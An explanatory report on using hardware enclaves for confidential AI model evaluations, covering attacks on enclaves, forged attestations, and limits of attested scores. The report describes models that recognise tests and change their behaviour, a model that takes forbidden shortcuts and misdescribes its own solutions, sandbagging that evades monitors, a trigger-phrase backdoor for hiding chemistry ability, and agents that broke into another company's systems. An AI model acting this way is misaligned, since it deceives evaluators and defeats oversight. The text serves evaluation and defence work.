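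### Attacks through software

A host can also attack an enclave without opening the machine. These attacks require control of the host's software but usually little or no special equipment. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, TDXdown and Heckler targeted Intel TDX, and another attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights.

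Vendors can patch many flaws of this kind, but Gloria Z notes that removing some of the chip features behind them would make processors slower.

In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD's signature check for microcode, the low-level code that controls a processor, used an insecure hash, so a host could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. Trask and colleagues' claim that every customer gets the same firmware depends on a working signature check.

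Hess and colleagues also warn of a possible leak that could expose an evaluator's secret questions. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces and looks them up in a table. A host can observe which parts of memory the enclave uses, so these lookups might reveal the prompt's words. The reviewers didn't try this attack, and Meta left the issue unresolved. The reviewers suggest running the tokeniser on the user's own device, which an evaluator could also do if the developer shared its tokeniser.

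The length of a reply can also leak information, because encryption doesn't hide it. A dishonest developer could train a model to give unusually long answers whenever a question mentions a particular pathogen, then watch the encrypted traffic to learn which questions mentioned it. Padding every reply to the same length would prevent this but would require sending more data.

### What a stolen key or readable memory allows

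Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report that a genuine enclave ran the agreed test and the model did well, even if no test took place. The forger needs neither the secret questions nor a working enclave. The key works anywhere until the vendor revokes it or evaluators stop accepting that chip. When Hess and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp, keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips.

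An attacker can also use a forged report to obtain new secrets. A key server that accepts the report will release the key that decrypts the model's weights, and an evaluator that accepts it will send its questions. The stolen key used to sign the forged report doesn't by itself reveal anything that earlier passed through a genuine enclave.

Broken memory encryption exposes whatever is in the machine's memory during the attack. In the usual set-up, this can include prompts, replies and the weights as they pass through the CPU to the GPU. The test score may still be genuine, but the evaluator can't confidently reuse the questions. An attacker who can also change memory, as with Battering RAM, might alter a score inside a real enclave and get the hardware to sign it.

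An evaluator that suspects a forged score can repeat the test on another host's machine, but repeating the test can't undo the theft of model weights or test questions.

Using a trustworthy host doesn't prevent forgery if the evaluator accepts an attestation from any genuine chip. A developer could rent a machine from a careful cloud company, buy a similar server, extract a key from it in its own laboratory, and present forged reports as if they came from the rented machine.

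To prevent this, the evaluator can accept only chips on an agreed list. Meta now publishes the identities of WhatsApp's machines in an external log, where auditors can look for processors whose keys have leaked. But Meta trusts each machine's identity the first time it appears, so auditors can't tell from the log where a processor came from or whether somebody had tampered with it before then.

### How the danger depends on the host

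The same attack is more or less likely depending on who has the machine and what they could gain:

| Who has the machine | What they might want | Main danger | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral cloud company | Little, though an employee could sell secrets | An insider steals weights or questions | Locked racks, a list of accepted chips |
| The developer, in its own data centre | A good score, or the questions | Forged results and leaked questions | Outside inspection, sealed servers, a repeat test elsewhere |
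| A customer, on its own premises | The weights, or a model without safeguards | Stolen weights, which the customer can run without the classifiers | Sealed servers, a list of accepted chips, keeping the most dangerous models elsewhere |
| A rival state | Another country's model, or a way to hide its own work | Stolen secrets and forged declarations | Evidence that doesn't depend on enclaves |

Hess and colleagues recommend several physical protections for Meta's servers. Security staff would watch the installation of new hardware and put numbered, tamper-evident seals on locked enclosures. Opening an enclosure would cut the power, erasing a certificate that the server keeps only in working memory. The server would then need a new certificate before users' phones accepted it again. The reviewers also suggest making enclave certificates expire after about an hour, so a stolen one would soon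 be useless.

These protections suit a cloud company with no stake in the result. In the developer's own data centre, an independent inspector would need to apply and check the seals, because the developer could replace seals that its own staff controlled.

On a customer's premises, a seal might reveal an attack only after the weights had been stolen, because the physical part of *TEE.fail* takes minutes. Cutting the power would make the attack harder, but the customer would have plenty of time to look for a way around that. Until vendors address physical attacks, a developer shouldn't rely on an enclave alone to protect its most dangerous model on a customer's premises.

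A rival state could attack its own machines with better equipment and more staff than the academic teams had. Gloria Z considers key extraction relatively easy in this setting. A state that obtained a vendor's certification keys could create valid attestation reports for any software, without a physical chip for each report. Inspectors would have to compare these reports with other evidence, such as electricity use and network traffic.

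### Keeping a tested model contained

An enclave's hardware protections keep the host out, but they don't stop software inside the enclave, including a model under test, from using the network. The encryption can also make the model harder to contain, because it prevents the host from seeing what the model is doing.

Google's outbound rules show why software restrictions may not be enough. The rules limit which internal services the programs in Private AI Compute can call, and NCC Group's reviewers examined more than 370 permitted dependencies. But Anderson and colleagues explain that the rules mainly reduce the risk of accidentally sending private data to the wrong service. They aren't designed to stop malicious programs, which can ignore them.

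For WhatsApp's proposed containers, Hess and colleagues recommend blocking outbound requests and filtering traffic in the surrounding virtual machine. This would also help contain a model, unless the model took control of the virtual machine and changed the filter. A second filter should therefore run on network equipment outside the enclave. It can't read encrypted messages, but it can allow connections only to the evaluator's address and limit how much data leaves.

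Gloria Z notes that a network cable's capacity physically limits how fast data can be stolen, even when security software fails. At one megabit per second, copying the 744 GB of weights in the earlier GLM-5.1 example would take about 69 days. A speed limit is much less useful in a cyber test, because a command that attacks another computer may be only a few hundred bytes long. For such a test, the model and its practice targets should be on a network with no outside connection, and the results should be exported only after the run.

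The parties can agree that the host will cut the machine's power if the outer filter detects an attempt to reach a forbidden address. The host can do this without seeing the model or the questions.

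## What an attested result shows about a model, and what it leaves unproven

Someone with a stolen key can forge an attested result, but a genuine result also has limits. Suppose an evaluator runs a safety benchmark on a model, and the enclave signs the score. Even if nobody has attacked the enclave and the hardware works perfectly, attestation supports some conclusions people might draw from the score much better than others.

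| Claim | Does attestation support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These weights were tested | Yes, if the program hashes them | Someone who can match the hash to a particular model |
| This code and data were used | Yes | Source code that outsiders can read and rebuild, with all settings in the signed result |
| This score came out | Yes | A margin of error and a record of all the other runs |
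| The same model serves the public | No | Signed replies that also cover the system prompt, tools and classifiers |
| The test was a good one | No | Checks for leaked questions, test recognition, hidden abilities and faulty scoring |
| The model is safe | No | Other tests, monitoring of real use, and an argument that the tests cover the likely harms |

A company could get from the third claim to the last in one sentence of a press release.

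### The model people use

A product's name doesn't identify its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of the company's flagship model and compares it with earlier models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models' figures may come from later versions than those it first launched. A hash would identify the version tested, but customers also need to know which version is answering them.

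A product's safety also depends on the classifiers and tools around the model. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that protect the public service. This is a sensible way to find out how the model itself behaves, but the score is for a configuration that customers don't use. In the public version, the classifiers may block dangerous requests that the model alone would answer. The public version may also do more damage if it has tools that the tested version lacked.

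The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, agrees that evaluators should test whole systems. But its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how to do this as an open question. The network's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, adds that the same model can have different abilities depending on which company serves it, for example because one company compresses it or limits how much text it can read.

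Attested inference, as in Attestable Audits, closes most of this gap if the signature on each reply covers the system prompt, tools and classifiers as well as the weights. It adds overhead to every customer request, whereas a test runs only once. The slowdown can be small on well-configured GPUs, but a large developer would have to move its whole service onto confidential machines to sign every reply. It could instead sign replies only for customers who ask, but everyone else would have to trust that they were getting the same model.

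If an attested service hides customers' prompts, an evaluator could also test the whole product by opening an ordinary account and sending its secret questions as a customer. The score would then cover the weights, system prompt, tools and classifiers together. This works only if the service also hides who sent each prompt. Even then, the most dangerous questions would leak if the classifiers report flagged messages to the developer.

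Products change more often than they are audited. Even correcting a typo in the system prompt changes its hash, so strictly speaking the old score no longer applies. The developer and evaluator should agree beforehand which changes need a full rerun. New weights clearly do, but a short repeat test might be enough for a new system prompt.

### Questions the model has already seen

A double-blind evaluation keeps questions from leaking during the test, but some may have leaked earlier. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that questions get into training data. A developer's software may copy a benchmark's files from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Some developers add the questions deliberately to raise their models' scores.

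In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaked test questions by training small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as those that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics.

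The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as GLM-5.1, so the numbers may not apply to models of that size. *The Contamination Paradox* cites earlier work in which leaked questions had little or no effect on models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size, as frontier models commonly are. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 public models and found that leaks mostly raised their scores by similar amounts. This is more reassuring for someone choosing the best of several models than for a regulator who wants to know whether one model passes a fixed threshold.

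Leaked tests can also make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has memorised the answers to a biology test will seem to know more about pathogens than it does, and one that has memorised refusals to a set of harmful requests will seem more cautious than it is.

An enclave can help detect whether test questions leaked into a model's training data. The signed program could ask each question twice, once in its original wording and once reworded, and report both scores. A large gap would suggest the model had memorised the originals. A small gap wouldn't rule out a leak, since the training data may have contained reworded versions too.

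Another method can rule out a leak of the exact questions. The developer publishes a hash of the finished weights on Monday, and the evaluator writes the questions on Tuesday. If the enclave computes the same hash when it runs the test on Friday, the model can't have trained on those questions. But the evaluator has to write a new test for every model, which is expensive and makes models' scores harder to compare.

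### Tests the model recognises

A model that has never seen the questions may still work out that it is taking a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was on while answering questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Neo Research reported similar test awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

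A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an evaluator only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal state. A second model judged whether the readings linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. It found such a link in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card barely describes how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% could reflect mostly trivial choices, or the model could behave very differently in tests and in real use.

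peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple experiment on a related model. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. After the researcher added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

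Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, its programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

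The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the difference. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. OpenAI's researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the study is a good reason not to assume that a model always behaves worse in real use than in tests.

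Counting how often models mention being tested misses models that recognise the test without saying so. Mentioning it also doesn't always affect behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models, unlike in the o3 experiment.

More realistic tests should help. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models can distinguish a given benchmark from real use. An evaluator could run it on its own questions before the attested test to find the ones that are obviously artificial. An enclave could also test the model on real customer conversations that the evaluator isn't allowed to read. OpenAI warns that models can recognize even these as tests if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

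Some tasks, such as running a nuclear power station, will always look like tests because few people ask an AI model to do them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested may be unavoidable when the task itself reveals the test.

The evaluator could build peralice's comparison into the signed program by running each task with and without the extra line. A big difference in behaviour would be a clear warning, but no difference would be harder to interpret, since a model that recognised the test anyway would behave the same way in both runs.

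### Hidden and overlooked abilities

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises the best-known early work, a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues, as showing that models could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general abilities. The people who control a model could also shape its scores this way.

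A developer could cheat on an attested evaluation without swapping the weights. It could train a model to answer chemistry questions badly unless the system prompt contains a certain phrase, then leave the phrase out of the test and include it in the product. The hash of the weights would be the same in both. An evaluator can catch this by requiring the system prompt to match too, but not if customers can type the phrase themselves.

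*Option-Order Randomisation* tests a model's answers for signs of sandbagging. When researchers told Llama-3-8B to do badly on multiple-choice questions, it chose answers mainly by their position in the list. Shuffling the options exposes this pattern. The paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated model could imitate one that really doesn't know the answers.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. Further training on just one correct example of the task consistently restored the sandbaggers' full abilities. But further training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that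 a model was sandbagging.

These false alarms matter less if the evaluator only wants to estimate what malicious people could do with the model. The evaluator can then report the model's score after further training as that estimate, without accusing anyone. An enclave suits this well because the program can train a temporary copy, test it and delete it without letting anyone take the weights. The signed result should include hashes of both versions so that readers don't mistake the retrained copy for the product.

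Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a weaker defence than it used to be. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. The company hasn't reported that Astra does this on its own, and says the model is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall.

A test can also miss an ability without deception, because the evaluator used a poor prompt or gave the model too little time to reason. Finding the right set-up, known as elicitation, takes repeated experiments. The network's *Best Practice* recommends running these on separate questions, since adjusting prompts on the final questions makes the score misleading. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for early exploration, 70 to 80% of the test for adjusting the set-up and 20 to 30% for the reported score. A 500-question test would then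 leave only 100 to 150 questions for the final run.

Elicitation is harder when both sides must approve the code before each run. They could make this easier by approving a program that accepts any prompt from the evaluator as encrypted data and strictly limits what leaves the enclave. The evaluator could then try dozens of prompts without asking the developer to review each one, and the signed result would include a hash of the prompt the evaluator finally chose.

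### What 500 prompts can show

In the Attestable Audits prototype, the model in the enclave gave toxic replies to 2.4% of 500 prompts, which is 12 replies. A different sample of 500 prompts would probably have produced a slightly different number. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p* on *n* prompts, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

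*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.024 and *n* = 500, the interval is about 1.4% to 4.1%. Attestation doesn't narrow it at all. The enclave proves that there were 12 toxic replies, but the model's true rate on prompts of this kind could be nearly twice as high as the score.

The parallel runs outside the enclave gave 2.0% and 1.7% with the same compressed model. Both figures are inside the interval, so they are not evidence that the enclave made the model more toxic. But if a regulator had set the limit at 2%, the model would have failed in the enclave, passed on one outside machine and scored exactly at the limit on the other.

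Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many prompts. Even if a model gives no toxic replies to 500 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a common rule of thumb for 95% confidence). At that rate, a service that answered a million similar prompts a day would produce 6,000 toxic replies daily. An evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

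All of this assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about. The interval doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. *The Evaluation Differential* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a measure of flattery differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

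### Publishing the best of 27 results

A developer that can run a test many times can also choose which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this had happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

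To see how much this could distort a safety test, suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true toxicity rate of 2.4%. It tests each on 500 prompts. (This is purely an illustration that borrows the number 27, and there is no suggestion that Meta did it with a safety test.) Each version should give about 12 toxic replies, but some will have more luck than others. If *F*(*k*) is the chance that one version gives *k* or fewer toxic replies, then the chance that the best of the 27 does is

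*1 − (1 − F(k))²⁷*

On average, the best version gives between five and six toxic replies, a rate of about 1.1%. The developer could publish this result with a valid attestation and appear to have halved its toxicity rate. Including the usual margin of error may not correct this impression, because about 40% of the time the best version gives five or fewer toxic replies, and the Wilson interval around such a result excludes the true rate.

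The calculation assumes that luck affects each version independently. If all 27 versions answered the same 500 prompts, many would tend to fail on the same hard ones, and the best score would stand out less.

A transparency log that records every run before it starts guards against hosts that hide results, and it works here too. The enclave would later add the score or a note that the run failed. A reader who finds 27 entries knows not to rely on the best score. Singh and colleagues recommend something similar for Chatbot Arena, with a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on how many private versions a company can have at a time, for example three.

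The log should group runs by developer and product, because each version of a model has its own hash and 27 versions would otherwise look like 27 unrelated models. The log should also give the purpose of each run. Evaluators often do small runs to find bugs, and these shouldn't count as failed attempts to get a good score. Writing down the plan for the final run beforehand, which the network considers best practice, makes it harder to relabel a disappointing result as a trial run.

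The log doesn't include runs outside the enclave. With a public benchmark, the developer can test all 27 versions on its own computers, pick the one with the best score, and log a single attested run of it. If that version scored best because of randomness in the model's answers, its advantage won't carry over to the new run, and the score should return to about 2.4%. If it happens to handle those particular 500 prompts well, it will probably do so again and keep most of its advantage.

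Secret questions are a better defence against selection, and they also protect the score from leaks. A developer that has never seen the questions can't select a version for them, and 27 equally safe versions will all have an expected rate of 2.4% on a new sample. The evaluator can also refuse to send its questions for a second run.

### Disputes over hidden questions

Secrecy also hides the evaluator's mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found a bug in one of the scoring programs in lm-evaluation-harness, the collection that ManaTEE's evaluation scripts may come from. The program marked only about 70% of the official solutions to the MATH problems as correct. The researchers fixed the bug with the developers and warn that some scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. An enclave running the faulty version would have signed the wrong scores.

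Developers find errors like this in their own results too. OpenAI set up HealthBench, a medical benchmark, incorrectly when testing Astra, and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. Anthropic used an improved check on Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results and found 11 cases where the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. It removed the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and Anthropic lowered one of its BrowseComp scores from 86.81% to 86.57%.

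Both companies could look at the questions and the model's work, but in a double-blind test the developer can't. It may learn that 12 of 500 replies were scored as toxic, but not that three of them were harmless jokes that the scoring program misclassified. Correcting those three would lower the rate from 2.4% to 1.8%. The developer also can't reproduce the nine real failures, which makes it harder to fix the model.

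If only a total leaves the enclave, the evaluator can't check the model's replies and could miss problems more serious than a wrong total. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, it cheated so rarely that the few flagged cases looked like grader mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use different numbers from those in its code. Someone has to be able to read the model's work, as AVERI's staff could in the Gemini pilot.

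Several remedies could reduce the problem without giving up secrecy:

- **A check on the scorer.** Before the test, the enclave runs the evaluator's own reference answers through the scoring program and includes the result in the signed report. A score of 70% would have exposed the MATH bug immediately.
- **Partial disclosure.** After the test, the enclave picks 25 questions at random and shows them to the developer with the model's replies. If 10% of the questions are faulty, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of them will be in the sample (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). The evaluator then has to replace those 25 questions.
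- **Later disclosure.** The evaluator publishes a hash of the whole test beforehand and reveals the questions once it stops using them. The developer can check them against the hash and rerun the test on the old model, but the correction may come a year after the result affected a decision.
- **A neutral referee.** Someone whom both sides trust reads the failures and decides which ones count. With 12 toxic replies, this might take an afternoon.

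Partial or delayed disclosure suits a toxicity test. Questions about making pathogens may be too dangerous ever to publish, so a referee with the right security clearance is the better choice for those. The developer can't point out a fault in a question it hasn't seen, so the referee should review every failure without waiting for a complaint. The referee should also read some of the passes, because the developer has no reason to object when the scorer mistakes a dangerous answer for a harmless one.

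To help the developer fix real failures, the evaluator could write new questions of the same kind, test the model on them inside the enclave, and share a few that cause the same failure while keeping the originals secret. The developer might train the model to handle only the shared examples, so the evaluator should test the next version on questions it kept back.

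## Other ways of giving outsiders access to a model

Much of what an evaluator might want to know lies outside any enclave, such as how the developer trained the model and what its staff noticed during training. Some other arrangements give evaluators this information, and some are cheaper. The table compares them with an enclave on a neutral host's machine.

| Arrangement | Who has to trust whom | Depth of access | Main cost | What it fails to prove |
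|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API with a no-logging promise | The evaluator trusts the developer | Usually prompts and replies | Very little | That nobody kept the questions |
| Evaluators on the developer's premises | The developer trusts the visitors, and the public trusts their report | Potentially records, code and staff as well as the model | Months of expert time | That the developer showed them everything |
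| Weights sent to a government body | The developer trusts the government's security | Everything in the weights | A secure site with enough GPUs | That customers get the same model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Both trust the cryptography and the checking software | Replies and scores | About 72 times ordinary GPU use | That the questions stayed secret |
| Enclave | Both trust the hardware vendor, and the host not to attack the machine | Whatever the approved code allows | Lawyers and code review | Anything that happens outside it |

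### RUSI's map of access and risk

The study by Hurel and colleagues comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. It covers closed models and private evaluators but leaves out government regulators, so it doesn't directly address a government that receives a model's weights.

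The study uses three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator gets the model's replies and basic documentation. The second adds, for example, the probabilities the model assigned to each word and permission to fine-tune it. At the third, the evaluator gets the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. An evaluator's level of access can differ between parts of a system.

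Hurel and colleagues list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction, where someone learns enough about how a model was made to build a similar one
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends

An enclave handles some of these risks much better than others. Egress control limits theft, and an enclave that shuts down after each run ends the evaluator's access automatically. An enclave protects less well against reconstruction, because valuable trade secrets can be small enough to fit within an output limit. It also can't distinguish the evaluator from a thief who has a valid password.

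The study recommends combining technical, procedural and contractual protections and matching them to each evaluation. An enclave would be one of the technical protections, but the parties would still need rules on who may use it and for how long, and on who is liable for a leak.

### An API and a promise

Evaluators already use the cheapest arrangement, which is the developer's API with a contract that forbids logging. It needs no new hardware, and the developer can serve its largest model without porting it to other chips.

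To check whether developers have broken a promise not to train on its prompts, the evaluator could include a few distinctive invented sentences among them, different for each developer, and later ask new models to complete those sentences. A model that completed them correctly would almost certainly have trained on the prompts, but failure wouldn't rule this out, since models don't memorise all their training data.

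The developer also risks having its model copied through mass querying. Hurel and colleagues count this as a form of model theft, and cite OpenAI's 2025 allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used its models this way. Developers normally look for such copying in their logs, so one that keeps no logs may not notice somebody copying the model with the evaluator's stolen password. A sensible compromise would be to record the number and timing of requests but not their text.

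### Sending the weights to a government

A government body that receives a model's weights can fine-tune the model, examine its internals, and run any test it likes without showing the developer its questions. Government testing is well established. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. But handing over the weights is a much bigger step for a developer than giving the institute access through an interface.

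In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A government laboratory would probably be more careful, but it would also attract more skilled thieves. Tlaie and Farrell put a foreign state that breaks into the evaluator's systems at the top of their scale of threats.

Each government that gets a copy of the model's weights adds another place they could be stolen from. If five governments each had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096).

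As with a test in an enclave, the recipient has to confirm that it received the model customers use. An enclave at the government's site would make the weights harder to copy but wouldn't rule out a physical attack.

### Proving a score without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to model evaluations. A zkSNARK is a compact type of zero-knowledge proof. The method works roughly like this:

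1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test questions. For each reply, its software produces a proof that the committed weights generated that reply from that question.
3. The developer bundles the proofs with the score.
4. Anyone can check the proofs against the commitment, without the weights and without trusting a hardware vendor.

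For years, this required too much computation to be practical for large models. The best current figures come from FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the prototype mainly as a way for users to check that a reply came from the model the developer claims to be running.

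The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time per token as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB and takes about 21 seconds to check on one processor thread.

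These overheads are far too high for a busy public service, but a small benchmark is now practical. One GPU would need about 78 minutes for a test with 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each (512,000 tokens in total), plus a 39-minute preparation step that the developer does once per model. The proofs would take up 9.4 GB. A computer with enough memory to check 24 of them at a time would finish in under eight minutes.

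Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the prover has to process just those. The proof would take far longer for a model that used all 400 billion.

A more serious limitation for secret tests is that the prover needs both the weights and the questions, so a developer who runs it sees the test. Running the prover inside an enclave would solve this, and the combination would be stronger than either method alone. An attacker who broke the enclave could steal the secrets but, even with a stolen attestation key, couldn't forge a score without also defeating the proof.

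A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through, and a bug in the prover could leak information about the weights. The team wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and it agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Evaluators inside the company

Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises, which the weights and training data would never have to leave. In 2025 they judged this "currently unfeasible" because no international body could inspect AI companies the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and governments might see foreign inspectors as spies. They considered enclaves the most promising way to protect secrets in a remote evaluation, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models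 with billions of parameters. The GLM-5.1 test has since shown that they can.

They also suggested voluntary visits until governments could agree on mandatory ones. Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access under the company's programme. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions,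 which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for them, including whether training encourages models to undermine their own safety controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
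- **Transluce**, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that they focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
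- **Goodfire**, which studies models' internals, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo hadn't said when its pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information looks bad. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved.

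Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He is right about the access described so far, since real employees can talk to their colleagues without needing approval.

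Even limited embedding can find problems that testing in an enclave can't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator could also test an early version in an enclave, if it knew which version to ask for. But no test of a model can show whether a company's monitors cover all its machines or whether anyone acts on their warnings.

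Outsiders can do some of this work without being embedded at the company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But an embedded team can also find documents it didn't know to ask for.

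Readers of an embedded evaluator's report have no signature to check, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgement and its independence from the company. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

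Embedding evaluators in the company also does not keep their tests secret. Evaluators who type questions into a company laptop have to assume that the company can read them.

### What the rules ask for

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. An enclave could be one of those means, but the article doesn't mention enclaves.

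Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to versions without safety measures. The code mentions trusted execution environments among its security measures for protecting unreleased weights, but doesn't recommend or require them for outside tests.

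Illinois's compliance audits, which begin in 2028, will mostly require documents and interviews, so the law will probably create more work for on-site auditors than for enclave engineers.

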